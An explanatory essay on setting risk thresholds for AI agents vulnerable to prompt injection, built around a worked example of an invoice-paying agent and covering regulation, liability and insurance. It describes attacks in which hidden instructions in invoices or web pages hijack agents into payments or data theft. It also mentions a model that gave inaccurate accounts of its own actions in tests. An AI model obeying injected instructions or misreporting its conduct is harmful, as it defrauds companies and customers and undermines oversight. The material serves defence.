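Regulators of factories and power stations have set thresholds for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defined three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies these regions to hazards in general and gives numerical limits for the risk of death.

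| Region | Chance of death per person per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop or reduce the risk, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | Continue only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a reasonable safeguard is available |

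A risk is "tolerable" when people put up with it for the sake of a benefit and expect someone to assess it properly, keep reducing it and review it regularly.

*As low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, means that whoever creates the risk has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $15,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. A simple cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but ALARP may still require it, because a company can refuse a safeguard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE says the courts have given little guidance on what "grossly disproportionate" means, so a company can't look up the right ratio.

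HSE's framework combines three ways of setting a limit: a fixed maximum, which protects each person regardless of the benefits to others; a comparison of costs and benefits, which prevents waste; and good practice, which gives companies a standard they can follow without calculating anything. HSE criticizes each method when regulators use it alone. It says fixed maximums can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. People make the same complaint about caps on what a hijacked agent could do.

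HSE says the numerical limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the annual risk of death for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, although the past death rate was low.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE uses a graph of how often an event might kill *N* or more people. The graph is essentially a loss exceedance curve with deaths in place of dollars.

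HSE doesn't expect the average business to consult the 2001 document, which describes how HSE makes its own decisions. In an earlier version of the nuclear document, HSE also warned that exactly the same limits don't apply to every industry. Companies use the framework anyway, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize the results in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but didn't intend to change the principles of the three regions.

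### When someone wants the accident to happen

Past gas explosions help to predict future ones because hardly anyone is trying to cause them, but the number of attacks on an agent depends on what attackers expect to gain. If the retailer doubles its refund limit and twice as many people try to cheat the agent as a result, there will be twice as many successes, each costing twice as much, so the expected loss will be four times as high. Pell therefore can't treat the likelihood and the size of a loss as separate numbers, as a safety engineer usually can with accidents.

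For this reason, and because they count only deaths, HSE's numbers don't transfer to agents. A company also can't put an agent in the broadly acceptable region just because attacks have been rare so far. It would have to show that even a successful attack would do only trivial harm, which is probably true of an agent that only answers questions from the public returns policy.

Much of the reasoning does apply to agents. A company can set a maximum risk that no benefit justifies exceeding, and below it keep adding safeguards whose cost is reasonable. HSE's approach to uncertainty also suits agents. When likelihood is hard to judge, HSE may give more weight to the consequences. It doesn't treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, although it accepts that repeated thorough searches that find nothing may be some evidence of it. Pell therefore has reason to give more weight to a long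 contest with skilled attackers than to six months without incident. HSE's stricter limit for the public is also relevant, since the retailer's customers didn't choose to have an agent read their emails.

### Four views of where the line belongs

Some advisers would rule out certain uses altogether. In its December 2025 report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers. A browser agent reads pages written by strangers while logged in to its user's accounts, so the worst case is severe and hard to limit. Anthropic has since reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. That weakens the argument that attacks are too likely to succeed, but a hijacked browser could still reach just as much. A company that follows Gartner's advice should decide what evidence would justify lifting the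 ban. It should also expect some employees to use these browsers anyway, on devices it can't monitor.

Supporters of measurement would accept any risk they can quantify and keep within a limit. FAIR applies this approach to a year and RATION to a single task. Measurement lets a company keep useful agents that a ban would forbid. But people may count what is easy to count, such as tokens, and leave out harms that matter more, such as a customer's embarrassment when strangers read her complaint. They may then assume the unmeasured risks are zero.

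David C advises assuming that an attacker controls the agent. This leads to a different rule, under which the company accepts only harm it can bound. How often attacks succeed then hardly matters, and the company asks only whether it could bear the result. The rule works best when the agent handles payments and worst when it handles secrets.

People who hold these three views disagree mainly about how far to trust an estimate of likelihood. Someone who thinks Pell can estimate the likelihood of attacks to within a factor of two has good reason to use expected loss, while anyone who thinks she could be wrong by a factor of 100 will prefer a cap, or a ban where no cap is possible.

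### Is an agent like a fallible employee?

The remaining view is that companies should accept agents as they accept staff, who also fall for tricks. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and wants people eventually to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Today's agents don't yet meet that goal, and in the same post OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible. Still, companies employ clerks even though a swindler might fool one of them, so it seems inconsistent to reject an agent that is no easier to fool than they are.

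Du and colleagues explain that permissions designed for people may not suit agents, because these permissions assume that most users act in good faith, that audits and punishment deter the rest, and that people work at a limited speed.

Speed makes the biggest practical difference. Suppose a clerk pays 10 refunds an hour and an agent pays 1,000, and a swindler has found an email that always gets a false refund. If someone notices after three hours, the clerk has paid at most 30 false refunds and the agent up to 3,000. At $50 each, the clerk has lost up to $1,500 and the agent up to $150,000. The retailer can limit these losses by slowing the agent down, but it then loses some of the benefit of using an agent.

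Scale alone is a weaker objection. If an agent and a team of clerks answer the same emails and make the same share of mistakes, they lose the same amount on average. But because an agent's labour is cheap, a company may give it more work, including messages that nobody used to have time to answer. The company may also give one agent access that it would have divided among several departments.

Clerks are also less likely than copies of one model to fail together, because they differ and can warn each other. But a convincing message impersonating the chief executive may still fool many clerks in the same office.

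An employee who steals may lose her job and go to prison, while an agent has nothing comparable to lose. This difference in accountability matters for deliberate theft. But prompt injection is more like fooling an honest clerk, and punishment does much less to prevent that. A manager can also ask the clerk what happened and usually get a useful answer. GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions in tests, which suggests that Pell shouldn't rely on asking the agent.

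Companies limit the authority they give staff. A new clerk may be able to approve a $200 refund alone but need a manager's signature for $2,000, and the company sets that limit without measuring how easily she can be fooled. The comparison with staff therefore supports capping an agent's authority more than it supports accepting whatever the agent might do.

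## What would a threshold look like for one agent?

Suppose a furniture maker gives an agent the work of a junior accounts clerk. The agent reads invoices that suppliers email and pays them from the company's bank account. An attacker can email an invoice with hidden instructions, or break into a real supplier's mailbox and send one from there. Every starting figure in this example is an assumption.

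| Input | Assumption | Where a better figure could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Injection attempts a year | 60 | A monthly search of the invoice inbox |
| Share that succeed | 0.5% | Tests of this agent with its own tools |
| Cost of each success | $400,000 | The agent's payment permissions and records of invoice fraud |
| First limit | Expected annual loss under $25,000 | The board |
| Second limit | Under a 5% chance of losing more than $250,000 in a year | The board |

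The company also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that each success produces one payment.

### The agent without a cap

expected successes = 60 × 0.5% = 0.3 a year

expected annual loss = 0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

A single success costs more than $250,000, so the chance of losing more than that is also 26%. The agent exceeds both limits by a factor of about five.

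The company could look for a model that resists attacks better. A success rate of 0.104% would meet the first limit, but the second is stricter:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ < 0.05, so *p* < 0.085%

That is one success in about 1,170 attempts. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,500 different test scenarios without a success to show that its agent was that safe. It would have to repeat the tests for every new model version.

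### Is $400,000 realistic?

Criminals were diverting supplier payments long before companies had agents, and these frauds are much better documented than prompt injection. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a supplier or manager by email. Losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) lists 1,217 cases in which criminals redirected payments from business accounts, with losses of £28.0 million, or about £23,000 per case, before banks returned any money.

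Insurance claims also suggest lower figures. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* gives an average loss of £83,000 for fraudulent transfers that began with a compromised mailbox. Coalition counts mailbox compromises as a separate type of claim, and Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* gives their average as $27,000.

The $400,000 assumption is therefore high, and the result depends on it. At $123,000 per success, the expected annual loss would be $36,900, which still exceeds the first limit. At $27,000, it would be $8,100, and the agent would probably meet both limits without any cap.

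But one agent could lose much more than the average. If the furniture maker lets its agent pay $400,000 invoices, an attacker has no reason to ask for only $27,000. The FBI describes a city office in Oregon that sent more than $6 million to a fraudster's account. The bank could recall the money because the FBI had flagged the same account a month earlier.

The company may get some of the money back. In the 3,900 cases where the FBI tried to stop a transfer, it froze 58% of the money. Recovering that share would reduce the expected annual loss to $50,400, which is still twice the limit. Recovery is also unreliable. In a survey of 465 people who manage corporate payments, 20% of the organisations that had experienced payments fraud recovered none of the money they lost (Association for Financial Professionals [AFP], 2026).

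### What a $10,000 cap changes

The company now has its payment program refuse any payment above $10,000 from the agent and send the invoice to a clerk. If the clerks catch every fraudulent invoice they receive, an attacker can get at most $10,000 per payment:

expected annual loss = 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000

highest acceptable success rate = $25,000 ÷ (60 × $10,000) ≈ 4.2%

To exceed the second limit, attackers would need 26 successes in a year, which is practically impossible at these rates.

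The cap helps because the company controls it. Dividing the cost of a success by 40 leaves room for error in the number of attempts and the success rate, which are much harder to estimate. Their product can be 8.3 times the estimate before the expected loss reaches $25,000. The company could tolerate 500 attempts a year instead of 60, or a success rate of 4.2% instead of 0.5%, but tripling both numbers would exceed the limit.

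A lower cap also reduces the amount of testing needed:

| Cap per payment | Expected annual loss | Highest acceptable success rate | Test scenarios needed, with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | 0.085% | About 3,500 |
| $50,000 | $15,000 | 0.83% | About 360 |
| $10,000 | $3,000 | 4.2% | About 72 |
| $2,000 | $600 | 21% | About 14 |

The company can also work with ranges instead of single values, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends. Suppose it is 90% sure that the number of attempts is within a factor of ten of its estimate, and 90% sure that the same is true of the success rate. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true expected loss exceeds $25,000 is 79% without the cap and 14% with it.

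### Stress tests

The company can change one assumption at a time to see which errors the capped agent would survive.

| Change | Expected annual loss | Chance of losing over $250,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | Under 0.1% | Meets both limits |
| Ten times as many attempts | $30,000 | Under 0.1% | Breaks the first |
| 20% of attempts succeed | $120,000 | Under 0.1% | Breaks the first |
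| All 60 attempts use one text that works everywhere or nowhere | $3,000 | 0.5% | Meets both, but could cost $600,000 |
| Each success produces 40 payments of $10,000 | $120,000 | 26% | Breaks both |
| Attackers request $400,000 and clerks approve a fifth of these payments | $24,000 | 5.8% | Breaks the second |

The 20% is the share of payments fraud attempts that succeed, according to AFP. Companies probably count only the attempts they notice, so this rate isn't directly comparable with one measured in a laboratory. A company whose agent was fooled that often would need a cap of about $2,000.

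When every attempt uses the same text, the agent meets both limits even though the company could lose $600,000. Without the cap, the company could lose $24 million, yet the chance of losing more than $250,000 would still be only 0.5%. The second limit restricts how often a loss may exceed $250,000, but not how large that loss may be. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for insurers in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Insuring more agents doesn't average out a failure that affects all of them at once, so insurers need other protection, such as limits on what they pay.

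An attacker can also get around a cap on the size of each payment by making many payments. UK Finance's figures work out to 1.7 payments per case, which would raise the expected loss only to about $5,200. But the FBI reports that criminals who take over a bank account may send 50 or more payments at once to different recipients. Software can do this just as easily through a hijacked agent.

### A limit on the total

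The furniture maker therefore adds a second rule to the payment program. The agent may pay no more than $20,000 a month in total to bank accounts that staff haven't confirmed with the supplier. Once it reaches that total, further payments to unconfirmed accounts wait for a clerk.

An attacker who splits a theft into 40 payments now gets only two of them. If staff find the theft before the next month begins, the expected annual loss is 0.3 × $20,000, or $6,000. Even if every attempt succeeded and nobody noticed for a year, the agent could send at most $240,000 to unconfirmed accounts, just under the $250,000 in the second limit. An attacker might still make the agent overpay a confirmed supplier, but the company would know who had the money.

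A more cautious company could set the monthly total at zero, so every new supplier would have to wait for confirmation before the first payment.

The total does not protect against clerks who approve fraudulent invoices. AFP's report describes a fraudster who controlled a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices that passed every approval step. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands. If the furniture maker's clerks approved that share of fraudulent $400,000 invoices, the expected annual loss would be about $103,000, and the cap would have achieved very little. To meet the second limit, the clerks can miss at most 17% of these invoices.

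The clerks therefore need a better check than looking at the invoice and clicking "approve". In AFP's survey, 94% of organisations verify transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records, not from the email. Respondents rated this the most effective of eight measures against email fraud, and 63% called it very effective. The furniture maker adopts this check for every payment the program sends to staff for approval. The agent must not be able to edit the supplier's phone number, or an attacker could make the clerk call an accomplice.

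### The price of the cap

Suppose the company receives 12,000 invoices a year and 5% exceed $10,000. The cap sends these 600 invoices to clerks, and the monthly total sends them another 60. The company can replace both assumptions with figures from its own ledger before setting the cap.

One employee manually processes about 6,082 invoices per year, according to a benchmark that Amazon Business quotes, so 660 would take roughly a tenth of one person's time. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) gives an average processing cost of $9.84 per invoice, or about $6,500 for all 660. Phone calls take longer than ordinary processing, so the company assumes $30 per invoice, or $19,800 a year.

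Xu and colleagues recommend human review when it prevents more expected loss than it costs. On the furniture maker's assumptions, the cap prevents $117,000 of expected loss a year. That is $177 for each invoice a clerk checks, well above the $30 cost of checking it.

However, if an uncapped success would cost only $27,000, the cap would prevent just $5,100 in losses a year and cost nearly four times that. The company might still want the cap in case the $27,000 estimate is far too low, but it should then describe the cost as the price of that protection, not as a saving.

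Suppliers may also wait longer for large payments. Ardent Partners reports that processing an invoice takes 8.2 days on average, and it may take longer when clerks have to reach someone by phone. The extra work is modest compared with what accounts departments already do by hand. The cap and the monthly total send 5.5% of invoices to staff, while an average of 18.4% are exceptions, meaning they have a problem that needs sorting out.

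### The finished register entry

The company must still decide when to review the agent and when to switch it off. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the first limit allows about 42 a month. The inbox search may miss half of them, so the company reviews its decision to accept the risk if it finds 20 in a month.

One successful attack would be weak evidence that the estimates are wrong, since they give a 26% chance of at least one in a year. But the same text might work again the next day, so the company suspends the agent until staff know how the attack worked. A second success in the same year would be a good reason to stop relying on the estimates, which give only about a 4% chance of two or more.

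| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk statement | An attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent pays company money into the attacker's bank account. No complete fix for this weakness exists. |
| Risk owner | Anna Reyes, finance director |
| Response | Mitigate with the controls below; accept the remainder until the expiry date |
| Assumptions | 60 attempts a year; 0.5% succeed; $400,000 per success without a cap; attempts are independent; clerks catch the fraudulent payments they check |
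| Controls in the payment program | $10,000 per payment; $20,000 a month in total to unconfirmed accounts; the agent cannot change either limit or edit supplier records |
| Controls by staff | A call to the supplier, on a number from the company's own records, before any payment the program has held; a monthly check of payments against orders |
| Expected annual loss | $120,000 without the controls; $3,000 with them, or $6,000 if attackers split payments |
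| Largest annual loss through unconfirmed accounts | $240,000, excluding payments that staff approve |
| First limit | Expected annual loss under $25,000 |
| Second limit | Under a 5% chance of losing more than $250,000 in a year |
| Cost of the controls | 660 invoices a year for staff to check, about $19,800 |
| Accepted on | 1 March |
| Expiry date | 31 August; the agent loses its permission to pay unless Reyes signs a new entry |
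| Events that force an earlier review | A new model version; a new tool or inbox; a change to either payment limit; 20 or more injection attempts found in a month; a published attack that works on the same model |
| Test after a new model version or tool | At least 72 different attack scenarios with no successes before the agent may pay again |
| Condition for suspending the agent | One confirmed payment to an attacker, or any payment that exceeds a limit in the payment program |
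| Condition for switching the agent off | A second confirmed payment to an attacker within 12 months; the agent stays off until the company has made new estimates and Reyes has signed a new entry |
| Who switches it off, and how | Tom Lund, accounts manager, or his deputy stops the agent and revokes its access to the bank; clerks then pay the invoices |

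## Who may accept the risk, and for whom?

Anna Reyes signed for a risk that falls mainly on her own company, a furniture maker, because anyone who deceives its invoice agent takes the company's money. Ruth Pell's refunds agent can read customers' names, addresses and complaints. A successful attack on it could harm people who never agreed to the risk and may not know that the agent exists.

### Who signs

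In most companies, the board delegates the authority to accept a risk. The board approves the risk appetite, senior managers turn it into limits, and a risk owner such as Pell can accept risks within those limits.

Some laws make the board itself responsible. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, requires a company's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, and members of that body can be liable if the company breaks the rules. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks. That standard is easy for directors to meet, and in 2022 a Delaware court dismissed such a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose hacked updates had let spies into its customers' networks.

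US federal agencies follow a stricter procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* gives the decision to one senior manager, the *authorising official*:

1. Assessors test the system's controls and report any weaknesses.
2. The system's owner may add a reply, but the assessors' original findings stay in the report.
3. The owner sends the official the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a plan for correcting the weaknesses.
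4. The agency's security chief advises on whether the risk is acceptable. If the system handles personal data, the privacy chief reviews the documents too.
5. The official authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation comes with conditions and normally an end date.

The official who accepts the risk can have a deputy do much of the analysis, but can't delegate the acceptance itself. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare in the United States, that official is the chief information officer. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of an entry in NIST's catalogue of controls, describes authorisation as a federal responsibility, so an agency can't leave the decision to its vendor.

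The official also can't be the system's owner. Pell wouldn't qualify, because she runs online sales and signs for the agent that serves them. It made sense for her to sign for the order server, since her sales would stop if it failed. With the agent, her department gets the savings while customers bear part of the harm. The retailer could keep her as risk owner and require a second signature from someone who gains nothing from the agent, such as the company's privacy officer.

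Under the federal procedure, a weakness no longer needs an entry in the plan for corrections once the official accepts it. This suits unfixed vulnerabilities badly. The weakness stays in the assessors' reports, and staff have to watch for changes, but nobody has a task or a deadline for correcting it. NIST also lets agencies drop the end date if their monitoring is good enough to support continual review. That would be unwise for an agent on a hosted model, because changes by outside providers can be hard to detect.

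Many companies may not know who authorised their agents. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note that draws on several surveys. In these surveys, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared accounts, 31% let agents act under a person's identity, and 68% couldn't reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. Security vendors sponsored the surveys, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The note's advice to give each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner and a business purpose, is still sound.

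### What the signer needs to know

Pell can make an informed acceptance only if she has evidence about the risk, and the vendor holds much of that evidence. Federal agencies must make sure that outside providers give them the information they need for this decision. A private company has to negotiate for it.

| What Pell needs to know | Who knows it | How she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read, pay and change | The retailer | A list of its permissions |
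| How often attacks succeed against this agent with its own tools | Nobody, until someone tests it | Her own tests, with the vendor's consent if its terms require that |
| Which safeguards come with the product she is buying | The vendor | A written list for that product and version |
| When the model or its safeguards will change | The vendor | A contractual right to notice, and time to test |
| Whether attackers have succeeded against similar customers | The vendor, perhaps | A contractual duty to report incidents within a fixed time |
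| Which weaknesses the vendor has found but not published | The vendor | A confidential briefing, if the vendor agrees |

A bank may be able to get all of this, while a small retailer will probably have to take the vendor's standard terms. Pell can still give informed consent to a loss she can calculate from the agent's permissions, but she can't honestly vouch for an estimate of its likelihood that depends on tests she hasn't seen. She should say so in her entry.

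Companies that use agents are responsible for some of the gaps themselves. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, the group behind a certification standard for agents. Only 21% of the executives surveyed reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use and data access. The others lacked at least part of the information in the first row of the table, which their companies could fill in themselves.

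### The AI Act: acceptable, but who judges?

A company can't accept a risk that the law requires it to reduce. The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Software that scores CVs for recruiters would normally count as high-risk, but an agent that handles refunds or pays invoices probably wouldn't.

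The current text of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and control those it can't eliminate. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand.

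A high-risk system is therefore allowed to have some residual risk, and a flaw without a complete fix doesn't automatically keep it off the market. But Article 9 gives no figure for "acceptable" risk and doesn't specify who decides. The most likely reading is that the provider judges first and a regulator or court may later disagree.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptability unworkable. It favoured adding reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, and giving regulators and affected groups a larger role. The final Act still doesn't mention cost when it requires providers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible. Taken literally, that might oblige a provider to remove every tool an agent could do without, since removing a tool is always feasible.

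A vendor would have a weak argument that Article 9 excludes prompt injection because nobody can eliminate it. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, but mitigation is enough, and a provider can mitigate prompt injection by restricting what the agent can do.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties for high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, deployers usually have to tell those people. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend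 the system. A recruiter who found that hidden instructions were regularly pushing unqualified applicants to the top might therefore have to stop using the system, even if the risk register had accepted that risk.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The definition of a provider quoted on the same page includes a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. An employer that built its own recruiting agent on a vendor's model could therefore have to meet Article 9 as well as Article 26.

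### The Cyber Resilience Act: selling a known flaw

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices, not to those that only use them. Its *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a known vulnerability that attackers can exploit, so the Act might ban the sale of agents when this rule takes effect on 11 December 2027.

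The Act probably doesn't bar vendors from selling an agent with a weakness they can't fix. The requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of a risk assessment, and another provision requires a level of security appropriate to the risks. The Act also defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions, so a vendor could argue that an agent with few tools and firm limits isn't exploitable. On this reading, the vendor has to repair a specific way of stealing data, such as EchoLeak, before the sale, and has to control the general weakness as a risk. No court has confirmed this interpretation.

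According to *Product Risks Today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act lets a maker weigh the danger of a vulnerability against a genuine reason for a short delay in fixing it. Cost, commercial strategy and the maker's appetite for risk don't by themselves justify leaving a known vulnerability unaddressed. This is much stricter than ordinary risk acceptance, in which appetite is the main test. But the guidance assumes that the maker is choosing when to apply a fix. If no fix exists, the maker can address the vulnerability only by limiting what an attacker gains from it.

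Freshfields also describes advice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that a maker may accept a vulnerability for a defined period if it records its reasons, an owner and a review date. The maker should also track the risk until a new release removes it, though such a release may never come for prompt injection.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has had to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A maker that blocks one attack can treat that as the fix. If the final report had to wait for a general fix for prompt injection, it might never be due. According to the same page, the Commission's guidance isn't binding,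 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a maker can be liable for compensation if its failure to supply a security update makes a product defective. Freshfields notes that this concerns updates the maker could have supplied. A vendor can fairly answer that it has no update that removes prompt injection, but that defence would be weaker if the claim involved an attack it had already learned to block.

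### Personal data and finance

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents that handle personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to the people concerned. Pell's register measures harm to the retailer, so accepting a risk well within the retailer's tolerance can still violate Article 32.

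In December 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. How this applies to prompt injection is still open to interpretation. A retailer would have a good defence if its agent could see only the current customer's orders, but a poor one if it had given the agent every customer's address for convenience, because a cheap and well-known safeguard would have prevented most of the harm.

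FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that the results are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider monitoring agents' access, deciding where a person must be involved, logging what agents do and restricting their behaviour. These suggestions create no new legal duties, but a firm's existing duty to supervise its business applies whatever technology it uses. FINRA does not specify an acceptable attack success rate or loss.

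### Moving the risk to somebody else

A deployer can try to make the vendor pay for a loss, but standard software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the furniture maker pays $40,000 a year for its invoice agent and loses $400,000 to a hijacked payment. Even if the vendor is at fault, the furniture maker recovers at most $40,000 and bears at least $360,000 of the loss.

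Proving fault would also be difficult. Standard terms tend to disclaim any promise that a service is secure or free of errors. A vendor that has publicly called prompt injection an open problem can also argue that the customer knew about it, and can point to its own safety advice. The Decoder lists OpenAI's recommendations for its browser agent, which include checking confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". That instruction nearly describes Pell's refunds agent.

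Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap for data breaches. For most deployers, a right to information will be easier to get than a right to compensation, and may be worth more.

Insurance can cover larger sums, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. The exclusions are optional, so a business has to check its own policy. They matter less for theft, because general liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A stolen payment would normally come under crime or cyber insurance.

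Those policies often pay much less when someone was tricked into sending the money. If the furniture maker's policy had a $100,000 limit for such fraud, the company would still lose $300,000 of the $400,000. Reyes should also ask whether the policy covers fraud in which an agent was tricked, since the wording may require that an employee was deceived.

Some insurers now write policies specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced one, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. This suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate over time better than it suits an agent vulnerable to prompt injection. If testers found that 0.5% of attacks succeed and one such attack later costs the policyholder $400,000, the insurer could argue that the agent performed no worse than it did in the assessment.

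AIUC-1 combines certification with insurance. The standard covers areas such as security, safety, reliability and data protection. Its developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. An insurer has good reason to want a standard that prevents losses, because it has to pay for them. But a company that also profits from certification has a reason to keep the standard easy enough for customers to pass.

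There is little evidence yet that certified agents are safer. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory that contributed to the consortium's briefing, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 is still in early adoption and that no large long-term study compares incident rates. He says early adopters of technical standards for AI security report faster purchasing and smoother audits, which are real benefits but different from a reduction in thefts. Koyejo also co-founded a company that works on AI security, so he has a stake in the field. A certificate can show Pell that somebody tested an agent's controls, but it doesn't compensate her customers and gives her little information about an agent with different tools.

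### Is "permanent" an excuse?

OpenAI compares prompt injection with online scams. The Decoder rejects the comparison and accuses the company of using it to shift responsibility to users. People can learn to recognise a scam, but training users does not change how a model processes its input.

OpenAI says it can keep reducing the risk, though it expects this to take years. In the meantime, it recommends precautions to users, because some of the risk depends on what they let the agent do.

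The warning is more than an excuse. David C, whose agency doesn't sell agents, gives deployers much the same advice. A vendor that kept quiet would also leave its customers worse off, because they might connect the agent to more than they should.

However, a flaw's possible permanence doesn't determine who should pay for the harm it causes. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For prompt injection, this suggests that the vendor and the retailer should share the cost. Only the vendor can train the model to resist attacks better, and only the retailer can decide that its agent may refund no more than $200. Capping the vendor's liability at one year's fees leaves the retailer with nearly the whole cost, including the part that better training would have prevented.

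Vendors can reasonably object to covering every loss. They don't see what access each customer grants, so they would charge careful customers more to cover the losses of reckless ones. A fairer contract could make the vendor liable for failures within its control, such as removing a safeguard without notice or not telling customers about a known attack, and make the customer liable for granting excessive permissions.

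### Harm to people who did not sign

The contract between the retailer and its vendor doesn't bind the customers. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a year that an attacker uses the refunds agent to steal the records of 10,000 customers. The theft would cost the retailer $50,000 and each of those customers an average of $20 in money and time.

retailer's expected loss = 5% × $50,000 = $2,500

everyone's expected loss = 5% × ($50,000 + 10,000 × $20) = $12,500

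The retailer's tolerance is $10,000, so Pell could accept the risk if she counted only the company's loss, but would have to refuse it if she also counted her customers' losses.

Those who would let companies decide argue that customers also benefit, since they get refunds in minutes and lower costs may mean lower prices. Customers have never voted on which clerks a shop hires or which database it uses, though both can leak their data. If every customer had to agree, one objector could block an agent that helped thousands. And if the law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, it already has a reason to take that harm into account.

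The last argument assumes that victims can claim compensation. A customer whose address leaked may never learn where the thief got it, and few people will sue over $20. The retailer would then avoid paying most of the $200,000. Fines and group lawsuits can make it pay more, but only for attacks that somebody notices.

Supporters of outside limits focus on the person harmed. A woman who complained about a medical product hasn't agreed to risk having strangers read her complaint so that other people's refunds arrive sooner. An agent could pass a comparison of total harms and benefits however badly she fared. A fixed limit, like the one HSE sets for risks to the public, would prevent that. Critics answer that regulators know too little about agents to choose the right number, and that a limit written for today's products could soon be too strict or too lax.

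A sentence in the terms of service is hardly consent to the risk if nobody reads it or can refuse. Some of those at risk aren't even customers. Services Australia had no contract for the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare portal, and neither did the patients whose records the agent might have reached.

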